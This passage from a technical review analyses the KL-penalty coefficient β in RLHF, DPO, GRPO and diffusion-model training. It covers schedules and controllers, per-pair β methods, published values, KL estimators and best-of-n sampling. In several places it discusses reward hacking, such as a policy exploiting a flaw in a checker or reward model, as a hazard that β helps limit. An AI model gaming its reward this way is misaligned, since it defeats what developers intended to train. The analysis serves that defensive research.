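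If resets worked only by cooling, a lower constant β should do as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models to summarize Reddit posts, with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. For a model with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no constant β tested did as well. Resets also helped two of the three other models and made little difference to the third.

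They attribute the gain to the optimizer. In each round, the gradient grew at first, then shrank after the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the trained model's answers. Resetting only after the gradient has shrunk lets the next round start where the reward is more reliable. However, training with resets takes many more gradient steps, which may explain part of the gain. Resetting the reference in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, made little difference.

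### Holding the divergence near a goal

A schedule fixes β in advance, whereas a controller adjusts it in response to the measured divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used such a controller in their 2019 work on language models. With a goal of K nats, it computes an error and then updates β:

e = (current divergence − K) / K, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1·e)

If the goal is 6 nats and the divergence is 9, the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence is 6.6, β rises by 1%. When the model is too close to the reference, β falls in the same way. Because no update changes β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

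The controller adjusts β to give the target distribution the chosen divergence, not to reach a low final β. It therefore adapts to the reward scale, much as Soft Actor-Critic does with its target entropy.

The limit on each update prevents sudden jumps but makes the controller slow to correct β. At the start of training, the divergence is zero, so β falls by 2% per update. If the model takes 100 updates to come within 20% of the goal, β will have dropped to 13% of its initial value. The model may overshoot the goal before β recovers.

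The controller also treats K as a goal, not just a cap, so it can push the divergence higher than the task needs. Suppose the reward only marks answers right or wrong, and the reference is right 90% of the time. Filtering out every wrong answer takes a divergence of only 0.11 nats. With a goal of 6 nats, β would keep falling towards zero, which would remove the penalty without improving the target distribution.

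### Should harder comparisons get a higher β?

In DPO, β can also vary with the data. Four methods do this, but they disagree about which comparisons should get a higher value.

| Method | β varies by | Higher β for | Lower β for |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Batch | Easy comparisons | Hard comparisons |
| Margin Adaptive DPO | Pair | Easy comparisons | Hard comparisons |
| ε-DPO | Pair | Pairs the model confuses | Pairs the model separates well |
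| DualLoop-DPO | Batch | Uncertain batches, or too much divergence | Confident batches, or too little divergence |

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, began with an experiment on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. When the two answers in each pair were of similar quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the win rate from 42% to 33%. When the rejected answers came from a much weaker model, a higher β helped. Their rule for each batch is therefore

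β = β₀ · [ 1 + α(M − M₀) ]

where M is the batch's average implicit reward gap, M₀ is a running average of M and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a batch whose gap is 0.5 above the running average gets a β of 0.13. One that is 0.5 below gets 0.07. The method also drops 20% of each batch, mostly pairs with unusually large or small gaps.

Setting β separately for each pair lowered the win rate. In a mixture where 40% of the pairs had weak rejected answers, it was 29% for DPO, 35% with a β for each batch and 17% with a β for each pair. Wu and colleagues blame outliers, which can push an individual β to extreme values.

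Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that the batch rule can even make β negative, which would train the model to prefer rejected answers. The alternative is to train a reward model first and use its estimate h of the reward gap in each pair. A coefficient c is above 1 when the gap is small, equals 1 at a threshold τ and is below 1 when the gap is large. The method multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

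σ(c·h) / σ(h)

unless the reward model disagrees with the label by more than τ, in which case the weight is 1. For gaps smaller than τ, the best margin m then satisfies βm = c·h, which amounts to a temperature of β/c. With c = 4, a vote of 73 to 27 has the same effect as a vote of 98 to 2.

This weight also filters labels. With c = 4 and a reward gap of 1, a label that agrees with the reward model gets a weight of 1.34, and one that disagrees gets 0.07. Part of the method's benefit may therefore come from ignoring probable mistakes, as in Horter and colleagues' work on cognitive biases, rather than from the temperature itself.

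The effect on easy pairs is weaker than Rho suggests. Above τ, labels that contradict the reward model keep their full weight, and solving for the optimum shows that the method can lower the fitted gap βm by at most log 2 (0.69), which is less than 9% of a gap of 8. In Rho's own experiments, boosting hard pairs also mattered more than damping easy ones. The net win rate (wins minus losses) against the original model was 42% to 45% for DPO, 48% to 52% with only the damping, and 80% to 83% with only the boost.

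*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach with ε-DPO. For each pair, the method estimates whether a slightly lower β would increase the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. If so, it divides β by 1 + ε. If a higher β would increase the log-odds, it divides β by 1 − ε. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

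In the formula for the target, dividing β by s multiplies the margin m over the reference by s, so a lower β separates the pair better exactly when m is positive. For whole answers, the rule would therefore lower β on pairs where training has already moved the model in the right direction and raise it on the others. The actual method uses a token-by-token approximation, which can give a different result.

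ε-DPO can also cool the target overall. If ε is 0.01 and 90% of pairs call for a lower β while 10% call for a higher one, β falls by about 0.8% per step and by more than half in 100 steps. Some of its advantage over a constant could come from this drift.

DualLoop-DPO, which Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, proposed, combines the two uses of feedback. Its fast loop multiplies a base value of β by 1 + 4H, where H is a measure of the batch's entropy, so uncertain batches get a higher β. Its slow loop changes the base value according to a smoothed measurement of the divergence:

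β ← β · exp( 0.01 · (divergence − goal) / goal )

This is close to the controller of Ziegler and colleagues, with a goal of 0.04. It ignores errors below 10% of the goal and keeps the base value between 0.05 and 2.

All four methods are designed to learn more from hard comparisons, but they use different effects of β. As in ordinary DPO, a higher β gives a pair a larger initial gradient but a smaller final margin. β-DPO and Margin Adaptive DPO lower β to get a larger margin, while ε-DPO and DualLoop-DPO raise it to get a larger gradient. Adam does not remove this difference in gradient size, because it cancels only factors that stay constant across batches.

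DualLoop-DPO relies on both effects at once. Its slow loop raises β to bring the model back towards the reference, which works if training is close to its optimum. Early in a short run, raising β could instead make the model drift away faster.

### Does a varying β still define a target?

β can differ from prompt to prompt, because the derivation works for each prompt separately. The target for prompt x is then p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β(x)), rescaled to sum to one. A developer could use this to allow larger changes on mathematics problems than on medical questions.

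A β that varies by pair generally does not define a target distribution. Suppose answers A, B and C to one prompt have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a rule assigns β = 0.1 to pairs with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.2 to pairs with a gap of 2. Dividing each reward gap by β gives a target margin of 10 nats for every pair. But log-odds add, so margins of 10 nats for A over B and for B over C imply 20 nats for A over C. No distribution satisfies all three targets, so the trained model is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears.

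Margin Adaptive DPO can produce this conflict. For example, when the rewards are 6, 3 and 0, τ is 7, and the coefficient falls smoothly from about 4 towards 0, its target for the fitted gap is about 11.4 in all three pairs.

Prompts in preference datasets often have only one comparison. A β for that pair is then also a β for the prompt, so the contradiction cannot arise within it. But β still changes during training if it depends on the current model or on the other pairs in the batch, as it does in the other three methods. The final model then depends on the order of the data and the length of training, and no fixed reward and temperature fully describe the training target.

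A developer who only wants some pairs to count more can multiply their loss by a weight and leave β alone. The slope for a pair becomes −wβ[p − σ(βm)], where w is the weight, p is the share of votes for the preferred answer, and m is the margin. The slope is still zero at the same margin for any positive w that does not depend on which answer won the vote. If the model can fit every pair, the weight therefore changes how fast it learns but not the target.

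### Do schedules beat a well-tuned constant?

The table compares each method with a constant β. A win rate of 50% means that the judge prefers both sides equally often.

| Method | Constants tried | Result with the method | Result with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDRL's linear decay | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005 | 57.2% accuracy | 56.8% |
| Resets, Reddit summaries, 1B model | Tuned | 78.1% win rate | 62.2% |
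| Resets, general instructions, 3B model | Grid search | 49.2% win rate | 52.8% |
| β-DPO without filtering, 2.8B model | 0.1 | 55.2% win rate | 51.5% |
| ε-DPO, 8B model | Result from an earlier paper | 46.4% win rate | 40.3% |
| Margin Adaptive DPO, 7B model | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | Net win rate of 31% to 35% over the constant | |
| DualLoop-DPO, 7B model | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | Wins 86% of comparisons with the constant | |

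Chai reported the largest gains, but with the weakest controls. Chai trained on about 300 pairs for 120 steps, with a single random seed. The best constant value was 0.2, the highest tried, but DualLoop-DPO could go well above that, so a higher constant might have closed much of the gap. One judge preferred DualLoop-DPO to β-DPO and ε-DPO in 91% of cases, and the other in only 64%. On prompts that tested safety, judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to the original model only 30.5% of the time.

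The evidence for the other DPO methods is better but still incomplete. For β-DPO, varying β without filtering added less than one point on the two smaller models. Wu and colleagues also found that varying β worked better than fixing it when they tried starting values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Lee and colleagues tried four starting values and found that ε-DPO balanced win rate and divergence better than DPO with or without resets.

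Rho tuned β over the same three values for every method, but β-DPO and Margin Adaptive DPO had further settings to tune. Margin Adaptive DPO beat β-DPO by a net 2% to 11%, on one model and one task. A uniformly lower temperature does not seem to explain its whole advantage over DPO. With β fixed at 0.1 and a maximum coefficient of 6, Margin Adaptive DPO gave hard pairs a temperature of about 0.017 and had a net win rate of 59% against the original model. DPO's best net win rate was 45%, although the values of β tried for it went as low as 0.01.

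In one of the fairest comparisons, Ackermann and colleagues trained models on general instructions and ran a grid search for each method. From the smallest model to the largest, the win rates were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a constant β. Resets no longer had the large advantage they had shown on the summarization task. Directly penalizing large gradients, without a KL penalty, did better than either, at 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%.

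Starting at a high temperature and cooling could also do harm. Pollanen reported lasting damage after a period of training at a higher β, although the extra training in that group could explain it. The case for gradual cooling is strongest when a single jump fails for a known reason, such as the noisy weights that Discrete Tilt Matching avoids. For ordinary DPO or reinforcement learning, the published gains do not yet show that a schedule is generally better than a constant temperature chosen with the same number of trial runs and the same amount of training.

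## Why do published values of β differ so widely?

Published values of β range from zero to several thousand. Most of the spread comes from units, because papers measure reward and divergence differently. Some comes from the training algorithm, which can make the same nominal β act as a stronger or weaker penalty, or as a different kind of penalty.

### Values in use

The table below covers three kinds of training. For preference training, *GAW-PO* (2026) compares DPO with related methods, including SimPO, which has no reference model. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains the open model OLMo 2 with a version of DPO that averages over tokens.

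For reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the values come from developers' reports on their models: *Tulu 3* (2024), *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026). For image generators, *dFlowGRPO* (2026) and *Flow-DPPO* (2026) use reinforcement learning, and *Linear-DPO* (2026) uses pairs of images that people compared.

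| Work | β | Reward | How it counts divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GAW-PO*, DPO | 0.1 | Votes | Sum over tokens |
| *GAW-PO*, SimPO | 10 | Votes | Average over tokens, no reference |
| *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* | 5 | Votes | Average over tokens |
| *Tulu 3* | 0.05 (8B model), 0.07 (70B) | Correctness | Subtracted from the reward |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 32B run | 0.001 | Correctness, divided by the group's standard deviation | Added to the loss |
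| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by subject, low or zero for mathematics | Group mean subtracted | Added to the loss, with a correction |
| *Olmo 3* | 0 | 0 to 1, group mean subtracted | No penalty |
| *Leum-VL Technical Report* | 0 | Divided by the group's standard deviation | No penalty |
| *dFlowGRPO* | 0.01 | Automatic check of image content | Over denoising steps |
| *Flow-DPPO* | 0.001 | Several image scores | Over denoising steps |
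| *Linear-DPO* | 250 to 500 | Votes | Errors in predicted noise |

Some papers also report 1/β instead of β. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained a model through OpenAI's DPO service with coefficients from 0.05 to 2, but reports the reciprocals, 0.5 to 20, so that a larger number means stronger pressure from the preferences.

### Reward range and answer length

The same β has very different effects on rewards with different ranges. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) used β = 0.1 with learned scores clipped at 20. If two answers' scores differ by 10, this β multiplies the target's odds of the better answer over the worse one by e¹⁰⁰. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the same β multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

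Answer length matters when a method averages over tokens. Ordinary DPO sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer. The version used for OLMo 2 divides each answer's sum by its length, so for two answers of L tokens each, a coefficient of 5 acts like an ordinary β of 5/L. That is 0.1 for 50 tokens, 0.01 for 500 and 0.001 for 5,000, so a coefficient that looks high is a low temperature for long answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly searched between 0.01 and 0.3 for DPO, but between 0.3 and 3 for a version with normalized rewards.

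Averaging over tokens doesn't change the temperature when it applies equally to the reward and the penalty. GRPO, in its usual form, divides both by the answer's length. But if the software gives one reward for the whole answer and subtracts β times the average divergence per token, the temperature for a 500-token answer is β/500. A β of 0.04 then gives a temperature of 0.00008.

### Group normalization in GRPO

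GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model currently succeeds with probability p. In a large group, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). After normalization, a right answer has a reward of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a wrong one has −p/√(p(1 − p)), so the gap between them is

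1/√(p(1 − p))

The gap was 1 before normalization. Measured in the original reward, the momentary temperature is therefore

β √(p(1 − p))

| Success rate | Gap after normalization | Momentary temperature | Value if β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | β/2 | 0.020 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | β/3.3 | 0.012 |
| 1% or 99% | 10 | β/10 | 0.004 |

The same setting of β gives a different temperature on each prompt, and that temperature changes as the model learns. If success on a prompt rises from 1% to 50% and then to 99%, the temperature rises fivefold and then falls back. The target is therefore sharpest where success is rare or nearly certain. This helps reinforce a rare correct solution, but if the model exploits a flaw in the checker once in 100 attempts, that exploit gets the same boost.

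Small groups weaken the effect. With 16 answers per prompt, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, and a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups contain no right answer. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so the reward term adds nothing to the update, but the penalty still applies. Averaged over all groups, the reward term is as strong as a gap of about 3.7 would make it, so the temperature is about β/3.7 instead of β/10.

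The temperature also depends on when the software subtracts the penalty from the reward. If it does so before normalizing, the division rescales both together and the temperature stays at β.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Olmo 3* subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The Olmo developers left out the division because it gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a compromise that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All the prompts in a batch then have the same temperature, and the divisor is less likely to be close to zero.

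### Why image models have such large values

In a diffusion model, many sequences of denoising steps can lead to the same image, so the probability of a final image is hard to compute. Without that probability, developers cannot compute the KL divergence between distributions of final images. They usually add up the divergence at every step instead, as *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) describes.

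*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) points out that this sum can exceed the divergence between final images but never falls below it. Substituting the sum for that divergence also changes the target, because training usually leaves the distribution of the starting noise fixed. Suppose half of all starting noise can lead only to images with a reward of 1, and the other half only to images with a reward of 0. At β = 0.25, the ordinary target gives the images with a reward of 1 a probability of 98%, but a model that must keep the original distribution of starting noise gives them 50% at any β.

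The largest values come from DPO. Diffusion-DPO, which adapted DPO to image models, used values in the thousands. *Linear-DPO* tried values from 100 to 2,000 and got the best results with 250 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 for two newer models. In these methods, the loss compares how accurately the trained and reference models predict the noise in each image. Training usually samples one denoising step at a time, so the loss that Zhang and colleagues derive multiplies β by the number of steps, T. With T = 1,000, a β of 0.5 becomes a coefficient of 500.

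Image size can increase the coefficient further. Suppose the model represents an image as 16,384 numbers. If the software averages the prediction error over them instead of summing it, the coefficient must be 16,384 times as large to have the same effect. A reported value of 500 could then correspond to a β of about 0.00003 instead of 0.5, ignoring a weighting factor that differs between implementations. Large reported values are therefore not evidence that image models need a target closer to the reference.

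Reinforcement learning on image models uses values of β similar to those for language models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) averages both the reward term and the penalty over the same 10 denoising steps, so the number of steps cancels.

Rejection sampling avoids the problem of measuring divergence. Anil and colleagues note that if one generates images from the reference and keeps each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, the kept images follow the target exactly. This takes many samples at low temperatures. At β = 0.1, an image whose reward is 1 below the maximum is kept about once in 22,000 attempts. Keeping the better of every two images takes far fewer samples. The kept images also follow the target for some KL-penalized objective, but its reward is reshaped to depend only on an image's rank, and no image can become more than twice as likely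 as it was under the reference.

### Which KL estimator does training differentiate?

Language models have too many possible answers for an exact KL divergence, so training estimates it from sampled tokens. For a sampled token with probability q under the model and p under the reference, the usual estimators are

K1 = log(q/p)

K2 = ½ [ log(q/p) ]²

K3 = p/q − 1 + log(q/p)

K1 and K3 both average to the exact divergence, while K2 generally does not. K3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used K1 to train InstructGPT, and DeepSeek used K3 in DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO.

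But training uses the gradient of the estimate, and a correct average does not guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the model changes both the estimate for each token and which tokens the model samples. Software that adds the estimate to the loss captures only the first effect, while software that subtracts it from the reward treats it as a fixed number and captures only the second. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes subtracting the estimate from the reward as the standard form for RLHF and adding it to the loss as the form for GRPO.

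Suppose the reference gives two tokens equal probability and the model gives the first one 90%. The table shows the average gradient of each penalty with respect to the log-odds of the first token. A positive value means that the penalty pulls the model back towards the reference.

| Penalty | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.20 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.20 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 |
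| K2 in the loss | 0.20 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20 |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the loss pulls the model toward the reference twice as hard as the exact divergence does here, and K3 in the reward pushes the model away from the reference.

Using K3 in the loss also changes the form of the target. Its gradient matches that of the forward KL divergence for each token, so when answers are a single token, training has the gentler target of the forward penalty described earlier. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.04, a model that reaches this target is wrong 3.6% of the time. With the usual exponential target, it would be wrong about once in eight billion answers.

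In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers and using values of β between 0.05 and 1. They then tested the models on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology.

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
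| K1 | Stable, best results | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable, weaker results |

At β = 0.05, putting K1 in the reward gave Qwen average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science tests over putting K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. In a further test with Qwen, putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient, also beat K3 in the loss alone.

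Shah and colleagues recommend estimators with correct gradients as the default. Their theory supports this if the aim is the exponential target, but the size of the advantage is less certain. They compared the methods at equal β, where K3 in the loss can impose a stronger penalty, and both methods did better at lower β. Part of the gap may therefore come from the strength of the penalty. They also measured entropy and forward KL divergence during training, but neither explained the gap.

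When the samples come from an older copy of the model, even K1 in the reward no longer has the correct gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects K3 in the loss by multiplying it by the sampling ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. The correction matters most for tokens that the model has made rare. If a token's probability is p = 0.1 under the reference and q = 0.0001 under the current model, plain K3 weights its gradient by p/q, which is 1,000. With the correction, the weight is log(q/p), about −6.9, multiplied by the sampling ratio.

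For language models that generate text by diffusion, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 in the loss. The method uses log-probabilities of whole answers, for which K3 can become extremely large. If an answer is 20 nats less likely under the model than under the reference, K3 is about 485 million and K2 is 200. In a test on Sudoku puzzles, K2 worked best of the three.

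### The optimizer also affects the best value

Developers usually choose β by trying several values, so the published number also depends on the optimizer and the length of training. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops when its gradient falls below a tolerance τ. For a pair with a single vote, the margin is then

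m = (1/β) log( β/τ − 1 )

if β is above 2τ, and zero otherwise. Its maximum is at a β of about 4.6τ. With τ = 0.0006, the margin is zero at β = 0.001, about 460 nats at 0.0028, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1.

Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model and plain gradient descent followed this pattern. The final divergence per token was 0.83 nats at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and values of 0.001 and below barely changed the model. With a different learning rate, divergence could peak at a different β. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which searched a dense grid of settings across several model sizes, found that good settings for one dataset did not carry over to another.

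Large differences in β sometimes matter little. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared GRPO at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04. The lower value scored higher on three of four tests, but no difference exceeded 2.4 points. With right-or-wrong rewards, both values are low enough that answers drawn from the target distribution are nearly always correct. The difference was more visible during training, when the model with β = 0.04 produced long, often nonsensical answers for about 200 steps before it recovered.

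### Training without a KL term

At β = 0, the formal target is pure reward maximization, and the reference model affects training only as a starting point. In practice, a small learning rate and early stopping keep the model from fully maximizing reward. The *Leum-VL Technical Report* describes a run without a penalty in which the measured divergence stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps.

Clipping is another restraint. GRPO and PPO stop rewarding a change in a token's probability once that probability has moved more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value at sampling. This limits the speed of change but not the total distance, because each new batch of samples has a new starting point. Fifty successive increases of 20% multiply a probability ratio by about 9,100. Clipping has no effect if the software updates the model only once per batch, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching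 Models* (2026) notes.

One reason to drop the penalty is to save memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, removed it because the model and its reference did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. A second reason is that an exact reward needs less protection against exploitation. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets β to zero for this reason. *Olmo 3* reports that removing the penalty allowed larger updates without causing overoptimization or instability, even though some of its rewards came from a language model acting as judge. Training without a penalty also gave the best results in a code-reasoning test by Shah and colleagues.

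An exact reward can still leave out much of what matters. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model trained without a penalty became much less truthful while improving at mathematics. The penalty can also stabilize training on old samples. When Shah and colleagues let sampling lag behind training by up to 20 updates, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, both at β = 0.005, prevented instabilities that appeared without a penalty.

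Another stability result is harder to apply to language models. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a penalty when rewards came only at the end of a task. But the models were trained from scratch, and the penalty pulled each model towards the copy of itself that had produced the latest samples. The penalty therefore limited the size of each update and did not define a fixed target.

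The case for a penalty is stronger for image generators, whose rewards are often learned scores or cover only part of what makes an image good. Liu and colleagues found that training on a learned preference score without a penalty made the images much less varied. With a suitable penalty, the model took longer to reach the same high reward but preserved image quality. They conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as early stopping in language models. *dFlowGRPO* reports that β = 0.01 reduced reward hacking and improved most of the scores that training did not optimize.

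An alternative is to change the clipping rule, as *GRPO-Guard* (2025) did for image models without a KL penalty. In one comparison, its rule scored slightly higher than the usual one on every measure of image quality after the same number of steps. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends placing a penalty in the reward and keeping it at 0.001 or higher, because the model drifts at lower values. The temperature implied by that value depends on the reward scale, the normalization and the estimator.

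## Can the right temperature be measured?

A β tuned for one reward model and training set-up rarely suits another, so developers would like to measure the right value for their own. To do so, they must find out how much of a gain in proxy reward is also a gain in true reward. Random noise in the reward, a small preference dataset and flaws in the highest-scoring answers can all reduce that share.

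### How much should noise raise β?

Take again a proxy reward r = v + e in which the true value v and the error e are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations σᵥ and σₑ, and the error averages zero. The best estimate of the true value is then

mean + s · (r − mean), where s = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

Here s is the share of the variance in r that is signal. A high score is partly luck, so the estimate shrinks every score towards the mean. If error and signal have equal variance, s is 1/2.

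Now suppose a developer would accept one more nat of divergence for β₀ units of true reward. With a perfect reward, the right temperature is β₀. With a noisy one, the developer should put the shrunken estimate into the target, which gives a factor of exp(s·r/β₀). This is the target for the raw proxy at a temperature of

β = β₀/s

If the noise and the true reward have equal variances, the right temperature therefore doubles and the best KL divergence halves. If the developer instead keeps a fixed KL budget, β rises by a factor of only √2, to offset the wider spread of scores caused by the noise. The target then has the same KL divergence as it would without noise, but gains only 71% as much true reward.

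A developer can estimate s by collecting true scores for some answers and fitting a line that predicts the true score from the proxy. The slope is the estimate, and when s is 1/2, its standard error is about 0.05 with 100 scored answers. The fit should compare answers to the same prompt, since differences between prompts cancel in the target. A reward model that only recognizes easy prompts would look accurate across prompts but could not rank two answers to the same prompt.

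The rule fails when errors are not independent of true value. In the three-answer example where C is an exploit, the slope is 0.71, which reflects mostly A and B because the reference rarely produces C. A developer with β₀ = 0.2 would set β to 0.28, which gives a mean true value of −0.62, compared with 0.27 for the reference.

### How much divergence can a dataset support?

Noise also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a law that links the number of comparisons, M, to the KL budget, K. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

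√( min( K, log M ) )

The model has a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each response is a suitable answer with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen before anyone knows the prompt or the rewards. A high p means many comparisons are relevant to any given prompt, so p is a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize.

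Two separate limits apply to the gain. One is the Gaussian ceiling of σ√(2K), which holds however good the data are. The other comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected lead of the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws, which is at most

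σ√( 2 log(1 + 2pM) )

To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair in a set of √(2M) responses. These roughly M comparisons give the full ranking, and about p√(2M) of the responses suit a given prompt. Choosing the best of those within the budget gains about σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))) when K and p√(2M) are both large. The same law holds for labels from a Bradley-Terry annotator, because a response's share of wins indicates its approximate rank after enough comparisons.

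Their advice is to let K grow as log(pM). With the Gaussian formula β = σ/√(2K), where σ is now the spread of the proxy scores under the reference, this gives a temperature:

| pM | K (nats) | β |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.33σ |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.23σ |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 0.21σ |

Ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats to the budget, so beyond a certain point the size of the dataset has little effect on β. Nobody knows p for a real model, but a tenfold error in it matters equally little. The gap between the two bounds matters more. With p = 1 and M = 10,000, the upper bound suggests about 9.9 nats, while the construction uses only 5.0, which gives β = 0.32σ.

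The theorem also concerns where the gain stops growing, not where the true reward starts to fall. Its construction uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true reward given the data. The scores of such a proxy are already shrunk, so raising K never lowers the expected true reward, but this isn't guaranteed for real reward models.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then measured the highest true reward that each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better than √(log M). For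 the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M on noiseless labels.

This supports the claim that more comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns. It supports the advice about K less strongly, because the fits concern the peak's height, not its position. The largest selection they tried, the best of 8,192 responses, corresponds to a divergence of about 8 nats, which is less than the 9.2 nats in the table. They also located each peak using true scores on the test prompts, which a developer with only the law wouldn't have.

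### Setting the sharpness after training

Retraining a model for every candidate β takes a lot of compute. Some methods instead set the sharpness when the model generates text, so researchers can compare many values without retraining.

Best-of-n has one setting, the number of samples. Let u be an answer's percentile, the share of the reference's answers that have a lower proxy reward. Without ties, the best of n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ and a divergence from the reference of

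log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Divergence (nats) | β with the same divergence, for Gaussian rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.89σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.52σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.40σ |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.29σ |
| 27,000 | 9.2 | 0.23σ |

Best-of-n depends only on how rewards rank, so it can have the same divergence as the target without having the same distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) showed in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for a single draw with distinct rewards, best-of-n matches the target exactly only if the reward has a maximum and the distance below it follows an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)β. They also showed that, for long sequences whose rewards add up step by step, the per-step divergence between best-of-n and the target approaches zero as the length grows, but n must then grow exponentially with length.

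Soft best-of-n, which picks among the n samples with probability proportional to exp(r/β), keeps β as a separate setting. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proved that the method's divergence from the target shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With few samples, however, lowering β soon stops having an effect. With sixteen samples, the output can't move more than 1.84 nats from the reference at any temperature.

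A developer can estimate how far soft best-of-n moves the output without any true scores. Phan and colleagues take log n minus the entropy of the n selection probabilities and average this over many sets of samples. If one of 16 answers has a 50% chance of selection and the rest share the other half equally, the value for that set is 0.73 nats. The expected value is never below the actual divergence and exceeds the target's divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. Developers can easily check a KL budget with this estimate, but it does not show which budget is best.

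Best-of-Poisson goes back to a single setting. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draw the number of samples at random, as one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keep the best. The chosen answer's percentile then has density

(μu + 1) · exp( μ(u − 1) )

Best-of-Poisson's distribution has the same exponential factor as the target with the percentile as reward and a temperature of 1/μ, multiplied by a factor that varies slowly. At the same mean percentile, its divergence from the reference exceeds the target's by at most 0.007 nats. When μ is large, β is roughly one divided by the average number of samples, so an average of 11 samples corresponds to a β of about 0.09. This β applies to percentiles and does not transfer to training on raw scores. Percentiles also don't show how much better one answer is than another, since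 an answer that is far better than the runner-up ranks only one place higher.

### Imitating another β by mixing two models

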